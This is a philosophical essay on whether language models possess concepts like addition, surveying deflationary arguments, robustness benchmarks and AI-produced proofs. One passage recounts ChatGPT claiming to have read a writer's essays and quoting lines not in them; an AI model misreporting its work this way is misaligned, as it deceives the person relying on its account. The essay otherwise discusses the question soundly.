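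A causal explanation makes the capacity superfluous only if it competes with the mental explanation and is better. Grzankowski and colleagues doubt that it usually does either. If a neuroscientist explained every movement of an accountant's pen in terms of nerve cells, most people would still say the accountant was adding. Explanations in terms of training have the same problem, because "predict the next token" covers a huge variety of tasks. Predicting what comes after "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic task, and completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a logic task. The training objective doesn't prevent a network from learning to reason from such examples, though the network may fail to do so.

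They do accept that some causal explanations compete. If a chatbot writes that it is in pain, the many reports of pain in its training text plausibly explain the output completely. A model can learn to write "I have a headache" from people who wrote it, and having a headache wouldn't help it predict those words. Sums are different because copying can't explain a correct total for two thirty-digit numbers that nobody had added before, and saying that training made the answer likely doesn't tell us how the model got it.

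The causal explanation is simpler because it assumes no mental states, but Grzankowski and colleagues think it gives up too much predictive power. It fits the answer 402, but it would have fitted 392 equally well. Similarly, one could explain everything people do as matter in motion without predicting any of it. A deflationist might answer that the account does predict that models will fail when someone changes a familiar problem slightly. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this prediction comes from a different hypothesis, that models match superficial patterns. A network trained to predict text could match such patterns or acquire a general ability.

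Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model does nothing but predict tokens because it was trained to predict them. This inference mistakes the training objective for a full description of the model, and it ignores posttraining, which optimizes models for other things. But posttraining helps a defender of the shared concept less than it may seem to, because a reward for correct answers is just another objective, and we can't tell from either objective whether a model performs addition.

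A model's design can sometimes rule out an ability. For example, a model with a fixed number of layers can't carry out long chains of operations without writing out intermediate steps. But showing that an ability is ruled out takes a proof, and for addition, the known result is that a transformer can in principle add exactly in one pass. Bender's argument doesn't include a proof. People's ratings shaped the chatbots, so it is at least plausible that the models learned to represent something about their readers, and nobody has established what kind of history a system needs in order to have a concept.

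### A table too large to write down

Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, gives the deflationary view a mathematical form. A Markov kernel is a function that assigns to every possible input a probability distribution over outputs. For a language model, the input x is the text so far, up to some maximum number of tokens, and the output is the next token y:

κ(y | x) = the probability that y comes next after x

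Højer argues that whatever looks like logic in a model's output is a statistical regularity in κ, which comes from the training data. The objective does not force κ to respect logic, so consistency is not guaranteed. Højer would therefore replace the term "reasoning" with "inference," in the statistician's sense of generalizing from a sample.

The paper also proposes two measures of how closely a kernel respects logic. One concerns changes t that make no logical difference to the input, such as swapping the numbers in a sum. A model is approximately invariant under such changes if, for all of them,

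distance between κ(· | x) and κ(· | t(x)) ≤ ε

The distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to any set of outputs. Suppose a model gives 402 a probability of 0.97 after "147 + 255 =" but 0.90 after "255 + 147 =", and gives the remaining probability to 392 both times. The distance is 0.07, so ε can't be smaller than that. The other measure, δ, concerns rules such as modus ponens. If y follows from x by the rule, κ(y | x) should be at least 1 − δ, so a smaller δ means the model draws the valid conclusion more reliably.

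None of this rules out reasoning. An ordinary program that adds by the column method is also a Markov kernel, one that gives 402 a probability of 1 after "147 + 255 =" and every other output 0. The kernel specifies the probability of each output for a given input, but not how the output is produced. Højer grants that a language model's kernel is only implicit in its weights and that this obscures its structure. With 100,000 possible tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different texts of a thousand tokens, and no network can store a separate entry for each. The weights therefore have to encode some procedure for producing the probabilities, and whether the model adds depends on that procedure. The memorylessness of Markov processes doesn't rule out reasoning either, because the input includes the trace.

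Højer is right that training doesn't guarantee logical consistency, but schooling doesn't guarantee it for children either. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that people accept invalid arguments more readily when they believe the conclusion, so a person's ε would also be above zero. If reasoning requires an ε of exactly zero, then nobody reasons, and if it allows a higher ε, the limit has to be specified. Knowing that a model is a kernel doesn't tell us what that limit should be. The view would be more informative if it predicted how ε and δ depend on the training data. Højer plans to test this on small networks trained on artificial text with a known logical structure.

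Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* that models generate text from learned associations, and that this text looks like abduction (inferring the explanation that best fits the evidence) because the people who wrote the training text were reasoning. Models may well have learned the form of such arguments this way. But pupils also learn to reason from other people's examples, so the origin of the form doesn't settle whether the learner has acquired more than the form.

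### Marks without a meaning

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) defend a more radical view in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. If they are right, a model's output doesn't mean anything, so a model that writes 392 for 147 + 255 has neither made a mistake nor correctly used another concept, and a model that writes 402 hasn't said anything true.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's first premise is that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has suitable intentions. Suppose Sita mistakes a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Her listeners can see what it is, so they will naturally think she is talking about the equipment, and on that reading her statement is true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to call it false, because she meant the animal. The plus sign is ambiguous too.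 In many programming languages, "147" + "255" joins two strings of digits and gives "147255."

They extend the premise to words that aren't ambiguous in English. Any set of marks could belong to endlessly many possible languages, so a speaker has to adopt the conventions of one of them, though this doesn't require a conscious decision. Sita has separate concepts for the animal and the equipment, and her implicit intention consists in the animal concept having led her to speak.

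The second premise is that language models lack even implicit intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that tokens often don't correspond to meaningful units, and that "bat" has the same numerical code whichever kind of bat the text is about. The same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, and nothing in the numbers it receives marks them as words. Its training concerns only which tokens follow which, so if it has any beliefs, they are about tokens. It also picks its words partly at random and may give inconsistent answers to the same question, whereas Sita's different ways of saying something all express the same belief.

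The argument about "bat" is weaker than it looks, because it concerns only the point where the word enters the network. Millière and Buckner explain that each layer then adjusts a token's numbers based on the tokens around it. By the later layers, "bat" can have quite different numbers in a text about caves than in one about baseball. The network could then have two different states where Sita has two concepts, and either could lead it to write "bat." Whether such states are concepts is still an open question. How software splits text into tokens can't settle it, and neither can the randomness in choosing tokens, since users can set many models to always choose the most likely one.

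Externalists would say that a model doesn't need intentions like Sita's, because it borrows its meanings from the people who wrote its training text. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen give the example of Lucy, who reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. If she repeats this, she says something false about Peano, although she knows nothing else about him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that borrowing also requires an intention. Externalists rely on Kripke's theory of names, and Kripke required a speaker to intend to use a name with the same reference as the person she heard it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark isn't talking about the emperor. Borrowing also wouldn't determine which meaning of "bat" a model had borrowed. Millière and Buckner report two attempts to do without the intention. Koch argues that a model's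 design replaces it, since developers built the model to continue existing patterns of use, while Pepp holds that mechanically repeating a name can be enough.

A defender of inferential roles would say that a model means "and" if it moves between sentences as the rules for "and" require. Hattiangadi and Schoubye are willing to assume that models do this. But an electronic AND-gate, whose output is on only when both its inputs are on, has the same structure without meaning anything. In their view, the structure amounts to the concept "and" only if it connects claims that can be true or false, and a model's outputs aren't such claims. This reply succeeds only if their case against implicit intentions does, so it isn't an independent argument.

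They still have to explain why the output seems meaningful. They compare it to the trail of an ant that happens to spell out an English sentence in the sand. A passerby who reads the sentence in effect pretends that an English speaker wrote it, and so gives it what they call ersatz meaning. With chatbots, this pretense is useful because it often leads people to true beliefs. But a model, unlike the ant, can usually answer a further question. If a model gets a thousand new sums right when people read its digits in the ordinary way, the pretense explains how readers get from the marks to the numbers, but not why the model produced the right marks.

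Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, reply that it doesn't take much for language to be meaningful. They think conventions and mechanical processing underlie the meaning of human sentences too, and that the same theory applies to chatbots without assuming that they have minds. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose among her essays. It claimed to have read every word, but quoted lines that weren't in them. Even critics of chatbots must take ChatGPT's words in their ordinary sense to call those quotations fabricated. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) also argues that language can be meaningful without communicative intentions, but concedes that explaining words such as "this," whose reference depends on the situation, will take much more work.

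If Stone and Stojnić are right, "147 + 255 = 392" is a false sentence of English no matter who or what produced it. They leave open whether the chatbot itself means anything by its sentences, so someone could accept their whole argument and still hold that the model has no concept of addition.

### Meaning on loan from a library

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, develop a position of this kind, which they call bibliotechnism. On this view, a model's output has meaning, but the model has no beliefs, desires or intentions. The idea goes back to the psychologist Alison Gopnik, who compares language models to libraries and printing presses, technologies that pass on what people have already written. A photocopy of a page about Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare even if the page fell into the machine by accident, because its words come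 from an author who was writing about him.

Unlike photocopiers, models write sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald use simpler programs to explain when such sentences have meaning. If a program picks words at random from a pile of books and happens to produce a sentence, that sentence has no more meaning than sand blown into the shape of letters. Another program replaces the name in a real sentence, turning "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Plato was born in 1564." The new sentence is false but has a meaning, because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original. In their view, a language model preserves a more general property of its training text, its intelligibility to people, so a model trained on gibberish would write gibberish.

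Hattiangadi and Schoubye base their objection on an imaginary language, English*, which has the grammar of English but very different meanings. If the training text stayed the same and only its meaning changed, the model would learn the same weights and write the same output, so they conclude that it isn't sensitive to whether people can understand the text. But people who speak English* can understand text written in it. A photocopier would also make the same marks from a page in either language, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies have meaning.

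Bibliotechnism can easily explain how a model refers to new numbers. A thirty-digit total may never have appeared in print, but the meanings of the ten digits and the convention of place value determine which number it is. New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person and state some true facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight," who wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died on the scaffold. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, although nobody in the training text had used it for him. In a still harder case, a model makes a picture out of keyboard characters and names the parts, which didn't exist before the model made them. Mathematical proofs also routinely introduce names for new uses. A model that writes "let N be the largest of these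 primes" may be using "N" for a number that no earlier author used it for.

Human intentions might give a model's words their reference in some other way. Lederman and Mahowald doubt that the people who rate a model's answers supply the reference, since they expect that models trained without ratings could also do the task. It is also doubtful that developers' intentions supply it, since they might have built the same model for a different purpose, or that a prompter's do, since a prompt could come about by chance. The reader's intentions are the most promising source, but relying on them may count too many things as meaningful. If frogs evolved to make a sound like "rain" on nights before it rains, people could learn about the weather from the sound, but the frogs wouldn't be speaking English.

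The problem disappears if the model intends to use "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre. Lederman and Mahowald think this gives some support to interpretationism about models, the kind of view Dennett held. They judge explanations in terms of beliefs and intentions by whether their predictions are accurate, cover many kinds of situation and are easy to derive. A model told that Lu is a professor of French history will probably write that Lu teaches students and reads French. We can easily predict this by supposing that the model believes what it was told, but calculating it from the model's weights is practically impossible. Lederman and Mahowald also have some sympathy for a bibliotechnist who denies that the invented names refer to anything.

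The comparison with a library has another gap. Copying may explain how "402" comes to stand for a number, but a library can't supply the total of a sum that none of its books contains. A pocket calculator can, because it has a procedure for adding, and like a library, it has no beliefs. A bibliotechnist can say that a language model is like a calculator in this respect, but then has to say what the model's procedure is.

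### Thinking about nothing but words

In *Why ChatGPT doesn't think*, Stoljar and Zhang (2024) argue that thinkers are by nature rational, meaning that they mostly respond correctly to their evidence. They argue that ChatGPT would not be rational in this sense if it thought, and conclude that it doesn't think.

In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) explain why the model would count as irrational. All its evidence would be about patterns of tokens. The fact that "Paris" usually comes after "The capital of France is" implies nothing about France. A model that drew conclusions about the world from such facts would constantly confuse words with the things they stand for. Its inferences might be correct if its conclusions were also about tokens, but then it wouldn't be thinking about anything beyond language.

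Gottlieb and colleagues reject the claim that thinkers have to be rational. A teacher who finds one bad inference, or many, in a pupil's homework doesn't conclude that the pupil made no inferences. But Stoljar and Zhang are thinking of a system that never responds correctly to its evidence, and Davidson would agree with them that an interpreter could find no beliefs in such a system.

The claim about evidence is easier to resist. A model receives only tokens, but it doesn't follow that any beliefs it has must be about tokens, just as people have beliefs about tables though their eyes receive only light. The gap between tokens and the world is also narrower in arithmetic than in geography, because the column method is a set of rules for writing digits. A system that had the right digits to put after any two numbers and a plus sign would be very close to knowing their sum.

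Gottlieb and colleagues propose that if models think at all, they only associate. Their test for an association, which resembles Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's, is that only repeated experience, or something like reward or punishment, can directly change it. Training seems to change models in this way. A model that had seen only the sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" would write "furiously" after "sleep" until it was trained on many sentences in which other words came next. Low ratings from people discourage an answer much as punishment would.

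The remaining case is conversation, which Gottlieb and colleagues call the trickiest. They maintain that telling a model something isn't a rational way of changing it either, and their conclusion depends heavily on this. If one remark about a dropped carry improves all the later sums in a conversation, the model has improved without any change to its weights and without the many repetitions an association should need. Even if Gottlieb and colleagues are right, a model might still have concepts, because associations can connect concepts. It could, for example, have the concept of addition without reasoning with it.

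### What each reading predicts

Sometimes an explanation without concepts is clearly the best one. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, applied simple pattern-matching rules to users' messages, and some users felt they were talking to a sympathetic listener. Lederman and Mahowald argue that even if ELIZA had fooled someone for an hour, its mechanical workings would explain its behavior better than beliefs would, because they also predict its mistakes. Anyone who knows the rules can type a sentence and predict the silly question that ELIZA will ask in reply.

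The claim that the model only predicts text has no such advantage. It resembles the function L, which an endlessly charitable interpreter defined so that all of Lucie-7B's totals came out correct. When the model writes another wrong total, the interpreter adds it to the definition of L, and the deflationist says that training must have made it likely. They can't be wrong, but they haven't learned anything about the model either. L is slightly more informative, because it at least gives a definite, if doubtful, total for the next sum.

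A deflationist can do better by naming a mechanism. Millière and Buckner describe a sophisticated skeptic who thinks models interpolate, meaning they succeed on problems sufficiently similar to their training examples and become unreliable elsewhere. This account predicts where a model will fail if the skeptic says beforehand what counts as similar. If the skeptic instead judges similarity by whether the model succeeded, the account again predicts nothing. The shared-concept reading also predicts nothing if its defender calls every error a slip.

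A correct prediction supports an account more strongly when the prediction is definite. Suppose a skeptic predicts that a model will correctly answer 15 percent of sums just beyond its training range, and it answers 14 out of 100 correctly. If the errors are independent, this result had a probability of about 11 percent on the skeptic's account, compared with about 1 percent on an account that treats every score from 0 to 100 as equally likely. The result therefore favors the skeptic's account by about 11 to 1. The prediction was also risky, since a score of 90 would have practically ruled out the skeptic's account.

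| Reading | Prediction for new sums | What it leaves unexplained | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared concept, with slips | Mostly correct totals, with errors that increase gradually or have a cause outside the adding | A sudden collapse for which nobody can find such a cause | Errors that fit another rule better, or a model that defends them when it sees the correct total |
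| Different concept, with a stated rule | The totals that the rule gives, which the model defends | Why learning from human sums would produce this concept | Totals that the rule doesn't predict, or a model that gives them up for the correct ones |
| Different concept, defined to fit every answer | No answer will ever count as a mistake | Why the model wrote these totals | Nothing |
| No concept, with a stated mechanism such as interpolation | Success close to the training examples and failure farther away | Correct totals for sums unlike any in training | Steady accuracy far from the training examples |
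| No concept, because the model only predicts text | None | Why the model wrote one total and not another | Nothing |

Interpolation fits Lucie-7B's collapse beyond thirty digits well. The model's success on new sums within that range is harder to explain, because hardly any test sum as a whole will closely resemble a training example. The deflationist can say that the similarity is between the parts, since the model has seen every pair of digits, with and without a carry, and combines what it learned about them.

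That could explain the correct totals, but Shea's schoolchild also adds by combining memorized digit facts. An account this detailed is no longer an alternative to the claim that the model adds, at least up to thirty digits, because it describes how the model adds. To remain an alternative, it needs parts that work together less well, such as a rough estimate of the total combined with a memorized last digit, and it must include a prediction of which sums that combination would get wrong.

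## Does the success survive when the problem changes?

A pupil who gets 147 + 255 right should also be able to say how many sheep a farmer with 147 has after buying 255 more. If she can't, her teacher will wonder how she got the first answer. Researchers test language models in the same way, by changing a problem so that the same concept is still enough to solve it and checking whether the model still succeeds.

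### How much a failure proves

Grzankowski and colleagues imagine a student who does well on her tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on tests from other teachers. The tutor would suspect that she had cheated, or that he had reused questions and she had memorized the answers. The same reasoning about models, which they call the robustness strategy, has three steps:

1. If a model has some capacity, it should succeed at every kind of task for which that capacity is enough.
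2. The model fails at one of those tasks.
3. So we should be less confident that it has the capacity, because the capacity is no longer the best explanation of its successes.

How much a failure should lower our confidence depends on how likely it was under each explanation. Suppose a pupil who understands addition would get a reworded sum wrong one time in ten, through carelessness, and a pupil who had memorized the original would get it wrong eight times in ten. A wrong answer then favors memorization by 8 to 1. But if the teacher had printed the sum so faintly that either pupil would get it wrong eight times in ten, she couldn't use a wrong answer to tell which kind of pupil she had. Most replies to the robustness argument claim that some test of a language model was unfair in this way.

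Critics have long taken failures on altered problems as a sign that models memorized patterns tied to particular content. Millière and Buckner describe "counterfactual tasks," which make trivial changes to problems that people find easy. Models that could solve advanced mathematics problems still failed at variations on the trick question about whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark from 2024, tested whether models could still solve school mathematics problems when surface details changed. Models have improved so much since then that these failures are poor evidence about current models.

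### A formula and the numbers that go into it

Barman and colleagues, who argue from Kripke's puzzle that finite success can't establish a rule, ran a newer series of tests. They took 214 word problems from GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics questions, and gave each one a partner with a different setting and different quantities but the same structure. In one problem, Janet has 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. In its partner, a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks a day, sets aside 89 for testing and 53 for calibration, and sells the rest for $17 each. One formula gives the daily income in both cases:

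(a − b − c) × d

Janet earns (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = 18 dollars, and the laboratory earns (347 − 89 − 53) × 17 = 3,485 dollars.

Each model solved the second problem of every pair directly. In a separate test, it read the first problem, with a letter assigned to each quantity, wrote a formula, and applied that formula to the numbers from the second problem. Two open models, Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-8B, got 91.6 and 90.2 percent correct when solving the problems directly, but 86.9 and 72.0 percent when using their own formulas. Most of the difference between them therefore can't be seen from the direct answers alone.

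Qwen3-8B may still have the concept of subtraction. A child can work out what Janet earns years before learning to write a formula with letters in it. Another of the tests suggests that writing formulas is partly a separate skill. On 190 simple addition and subtraction problems, Qwen3-8B gave the right number 90.0 percent of the time and the right formula 64.7 percent of the time. After it had seen five worked examples, its formula score rose to 76.3 percent, while its number score hardly changed. With the same help, several smaller models did better with formulas than with numbers. The scoring also required an exact match, so a model could lose credit for writing b + a where the answer key had a + b.

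A third test produced the opposite pattern. Llama-3.1-8B had to carry out up to five operations in a row, such as adding, doubling and squaring. When it gave only the final result, it was right 83.8 percent of the time with letters but 27.5 percent with small whole numbers, although it got 99.6 percent of the individual calculations right on their own. When it also wrote down the intermediate results, its score with numbers rose to 97.2 percent. It had less to work out before writing each result, and it can't have acquired the concept of doubling between the two conditions.

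The largest drop came when Barman and colleagues changed the quantities so that the biggest number in each problem had thirteen digits. Qwen3-32B then got 43.5 percent right with its own formulas, and Qwen3-8B got 30.4 percent. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 59.3 percent to 2.3 percent, although it had written the right formula for more than 85 percent of the original problems. Qwen3-32B also did poorly on the long numbers when it solved the problems directly, without a formula, getting 36.4 percent right, or 45.3 percent if it also received a list saying which number was which. The low scores with formulas therefore don't necessarily mean that these models fail to grasp that a letter in a formula can stand for any number.

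The errors therefore seem to come from calculating with long numbers, which the test conditions made harder. The researchers had turned off Qwen's thinking mode, in which it writes a long trace before answering, and limited each answer to 1,024 tokens. A person multiplying thirteen-digit numbers with little room for working would also make more mistakes. The researchers also marked a rounded decimal wrong if the exact answer was a fraction like 1/3.

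### Following a rule one step at a time

A model can also fail to apply a rule that it has just read. Barman and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B a column-by-column rule for addition. It got 90 five-digit sums right but executed the rule correctly in only 24 of those. The true count may be lower, because none passed a more lenient check reported in the paper's appendix. At thirty-five digits, Qwen3-32B got 39 of 100 sums right, and Llama-3.1-70B, which got 82 right at five digits, got none.

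After each column, the models had to write down the carry, the digits of the answer so far, and what remained of the two numbers, which shows where Qwen3-32B departed from the rule. It removed the last digits correctly almost every time, but the carry it wrote was right in only 49.4 percent of steps, about as often as if it had always written the same carry. For 55,900 + 40,560, it recorded every new digit of the answer as 0 and reached a state that represented 100,000. It still gave the correct total, 96,460.

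Qwen3-32B must have had some other way of adding these numbers. Its failure with the supplied rule is therefore weak evidence that it can't add, since an adult who adds well by her own method may also make mistakes with an unfamiliar one. The failure is much better evidence against the common claim that a model must have followed a rule if it read the rule and then answered correctly.

A geometry test supports the same point with other models. Barman and colleagues asked 500 yes-or-no questions that required applying a stated criterion, such as one for whether three points lie on a line. The correct answer was "yes" for half the questions, so guessing would have earned about 50 percent. Qwen3-32B answered 62.0 percent correctly and OLMo-2-32B 57.4 percent. Despite these similar scores, Qwen3-32B gave a sound derivation for nearly all its correct answers, while OLMo-2-32B did so for fewer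 than a third.

The researchers also tested the concept of "every." They asked Llama-3.1-70B whether all the numbers in a sequence were positive, and told it to assume they were until it found one that wasn't. The instruction helped with short and medium sequences, but accuracy still collapsed as the sequences grew. Someone who understands "every" knows that it means the same thing however long the list is, though she may lose her place in a long one.

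Models may also fail at longer addition problems partly because they lose their place. Barman and colleagues trained a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on sums of up to twenty digits, and it got none right at twenty-one or twenty-two. When they then trained it with labels marking each digit's column, it got 72.9 percent of those longer sums right, and 34.2 percent at twenty-three and twenty-four digits. Since the labels contain no information about carrying, much of the original failure came from trouble lining up the digits. But the model had the labels throughout training, so they may have led it to learn a better procedure rather than removed an obstacle to one it already had.

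All these experiments used open models, the largest with 70 billion weights. Such models are useful because researchers can retrain them and control the conditions closely, but their scores don't measure what the strongest current models can do.

### Defining a concept and using it

Someone who can explain that a haiku has three lines of five, seven and five syllables can normally recognize one. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) ask why a few questions are enough to test whether a person understands a concept, and whether the same questions work for models.

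They represent an interpretation of a concept as a function f that sorts examples into valid and invalid ones. The correct interpretation is f*. There are countless incorrect functions, but people adopt only a few of them. A person who thinks that the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A keystone is a minimal set of questions that only people with the correct interpretation answer correctly:

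if f is an interpretation that a human might have, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in the keystone, then f = f*

A model has potemkin understanding if it answers all the keystone questions correctly but interprets the concept incorrectly. For example, a model could pass a test of small sums while interpreting "plus" as Kripke's quus, a function that matches addition for small numbers but not for larger ones. Teachers can ignore this possibility because pupils don't interpret "plus" that way. Before using the same test on a model, we would need evidence that models misunderstand addition only in the ways people do.

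Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models could use concepts they had defined correctly. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2 percent of the definitions were correct. When asked to use the concepts they had defined correctly, the models failed 40 percent of the time at producing an example, and equally often at editing a text so that it became an example or stopped being one. They got a little over a quarter wrong when sorting examples from non-examples (a failure rate of 0.55, where 1 means guessing). In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that it didn't rhyme.

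These failures could mean that the models had different concepts and applied them consistently. Mancoridis and colleagues tested this by having models write an example or a non-example of a concept, then classify it in a separate query. If a model has its own consistent concept of a slant rhyme, its two responses should agree. GPT-4o scored 0.64 for incoherence, where 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is no better than chance, which is evidence against this explanation of its errors. But o3-mini, a model trained to write out its reasoning, scored only 0.03.

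Definitions are a questionable choice of keystone, because plenty of students can recite a definition they can't use. When Mancoridis and colleagues also required models to sort several examples correctly, the models that passed did only modestly better on further examples. It is also unclear how well people would have done, because the paper gives no human scores on the same tasks, though it does give examples of errors that nobody who understood the concept would make. All the models in the study are now old.

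For many concepts, it is also hard to say what counts as an error. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 look for counterexamples to definitions of everyday concepts such as "game" and "friend." Five expert judges accepted an average of 32 percent of a sample of sixty counterexamples, while Opus accepted 60 percent. In one counterexample, children play make-believe with no fixed rules. Opus counted this as a game, and four of the five judges did not. It would be strange to conclude that the fifth judge lacked the concept of a game. Pairs of judges agreed on 57 to 78 percent of the items, depending on the pair, and Opus agreed with the majority on 68 percent. When Opus disagreed with a judge, it had nearly always accepted a counterexample that the judge rejected. Opus may share the judges' concepts of games and friends but be too lenient toward counterexamples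 in general.

### Failures with another cause

Even a clear error can have a cause that has little to do with the concept being tested. Grzankowski and colleagues apply the distinction between competence and performance here, and mention three things that can keep a model from showing what it can do: extra task demands, limits on computation, and interference from other mechanisms. Llama-3.1-8B's jump from 27.5 to 97.2 percent when it wrote down intermediate results is a good example of a limit on computation.

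In a well-known example, many models used to miscount the r's in "strawberry." The software may split the word into the tokens "str," "aw" and "berry," so the model doesn't receive the individual letters. The error may then come from missing information rather than an inability to count. Putting spaces between the letters tests this explanation. If the model then counts correctly, the problem was access to the letters, but if it still gets the answer wrong, tokenization is no longer a good explanation.

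Another reply is that people also fail when only the content of a problem changes. In the Wason selection task, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Many people get it wrong when asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule. The answer is A and 7. They do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be of legal age and each card shows a customer's drink or age. The logic is the same in both versions, but nobody concludes that people who fail the first lack the concept of "if."

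Millière and Buckner report that Lampinen and colleagues found the same kind of content effect in language models. The models did better when the logical answer was also believable, and they were less confident on problems that people took longer to solve. Other researchers found that a model may form a general circuit for syllogisms that doesn't depend on their content, but that conflicting knowledge elsewhere in the network can override it. If so, this is a case that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum allow, in which a system has a rule of inference but something else interferes with it.

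Grzankowski and colleagues make a similar comparison for riddles. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two," although they know that the ark was Noah's. Models made a comparable mistake with an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and the surgeon who is due to treat his son says, "I can't operate, that boy is my son." Models gave the traditional answer, that the surgeon is the boy's mother, even when the riddle was changed so that the mother died in the crash.

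These comparisons show that one silly answer doesn't prove a model lacks a concept, but they don't establish that it has the concept, because similar errors can have different causes. A model might show a content effect because something interferes with a general rule it has, or because it has no rule and only associations between contents. And a person who answers "two" usually sees the mistake as soon as someone repeats "Moses" with emphasis.

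It is also unclear how different a new problem has to be for the test to be fair. A model may succeed when only the names have changed because it has memorized something very similar, but when everything has changed it may fail because the presentation is unfamiliar, as people also do. Grzankowski and colleagues think critics should be able to say how much novelty a fair test requires. Critics should also say which capacity they are testing, because a model that can't write (a − b − c) × d may be unable to do algebra but still able to subtract.

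### Where the strongest models still fail

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. The questions come in 136 families, each with one original question and three variants that change such things as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. Every model answered every question six times, without tools.

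The five best models got 96 to 98 percent of their answers right. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four attempts each. On this stricter measure, the same five averaged 85.8 percent, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4 percent. Yet these models solved at least one question in every family, so they could do what each family required some of the time.

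GPT-6.2 Astra's errors don't look like random slips. It got 97.8 percent of its answers right, and if its errors were independent, it would get all sixteen answers in a family right with probability

0.978¹⁶ ≈ 0.70,

well below the actual 92.4 percent. It also got at least one of four attempts at a question right 97.9 percent of the time, and all four right 97.5 percent of the time. So on nearly every question it was either always right or always wrong.

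A missing concept doesn't explain the errors well either. A model that lacked the concept a family tests should fail the whole family, but among the twelve best models, failing one question only weakly predicted failing its variants. Most families with any error had errors on just one question, often the same one for different companies' models. In one family about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, although the researchers had checked that its logic matched the others. Changes that look trivial to people can evidently make a question much harder for models, so one failed variant is weak evidence that a model lacks a concept.

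Kelly and colleagues attribute 73 percent of the remaining errors to visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging which way an arrow points. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3 percent on the strict measure for questions about mathematics and manipulating symbols, and two of Google's Gemini 4 models scored 97.5 percent. One of them, Gemini 4 Carbon, fell to 55.1 percent on these questions when set to think less before answering, but lost only about three points on questions about images.

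The older kind of failure has become rarer but hasn't disappeared. In about 8 percent of the wrong answers, a model missed the changed detail and solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise.

People also made plenty of errors. Individual people answered 90.8 percent of the original questions correctly, but that figure is inflated because the researchers had dropped every question that fewer than three out of four people solved. In the larger pool, people did worst on mathematics and language and best on images, the reverse of the models. Three out of four people named a real treaty when asked about an event that never happened. Nobody tested whether people would give sixteen correct answers in a row, so there is no human score to compare with the 92.4 percent. The questions are also harder for models than everyday ones, since Kelly and colleagues kept only questions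 that at least one model had already failed.

### Proofs that nobody had written

If failing at an easy variation should lower our confidence that a model has a concept, solving a problem far from its training examples should raise it. In May 2026, for example, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs in a set of n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) called the result the first historically significant proof by an AI model and reported that it used ideas from a distant area of mathematics.

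Around the beginning of August, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems whose main results had seen no progress for at least a decade, along with versions in the proof-checking language Lean. Yuen (2026) writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that he had spent a couple of years in graduate school on the topic of one of these problems. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians confirmed its steps with several checking programs.

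A model can't retrieve a proof that nobody has written. The Riemann proof is probably longer than all the Lean code people had ever written, so it can't be a patchwork of long copied passages. The unit distance result is also hard to explain as imitation, because a model that repeated the prevailing opinion would have tried to prove the conjecture rather than refute it. The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood, quoted in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, said people probably made little progress because they believed the conjecture was true.

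The model may still have retrieved the mathematical tools it used, since Scientific American reports that they were already known and only their application to this problem was new. But human mathematicians mostly work with known tools too, and choosing among them is a large part of the work. Suppose a proof has a hundred steps, with ten valid ways to continue at each. That makes 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences. A program like Lean can reject an invalid step, but it can't identify which valid steps lead toward the theorem. A system that finds such a proof must be sensitive to something about the problem that makes some steps more promising than others.

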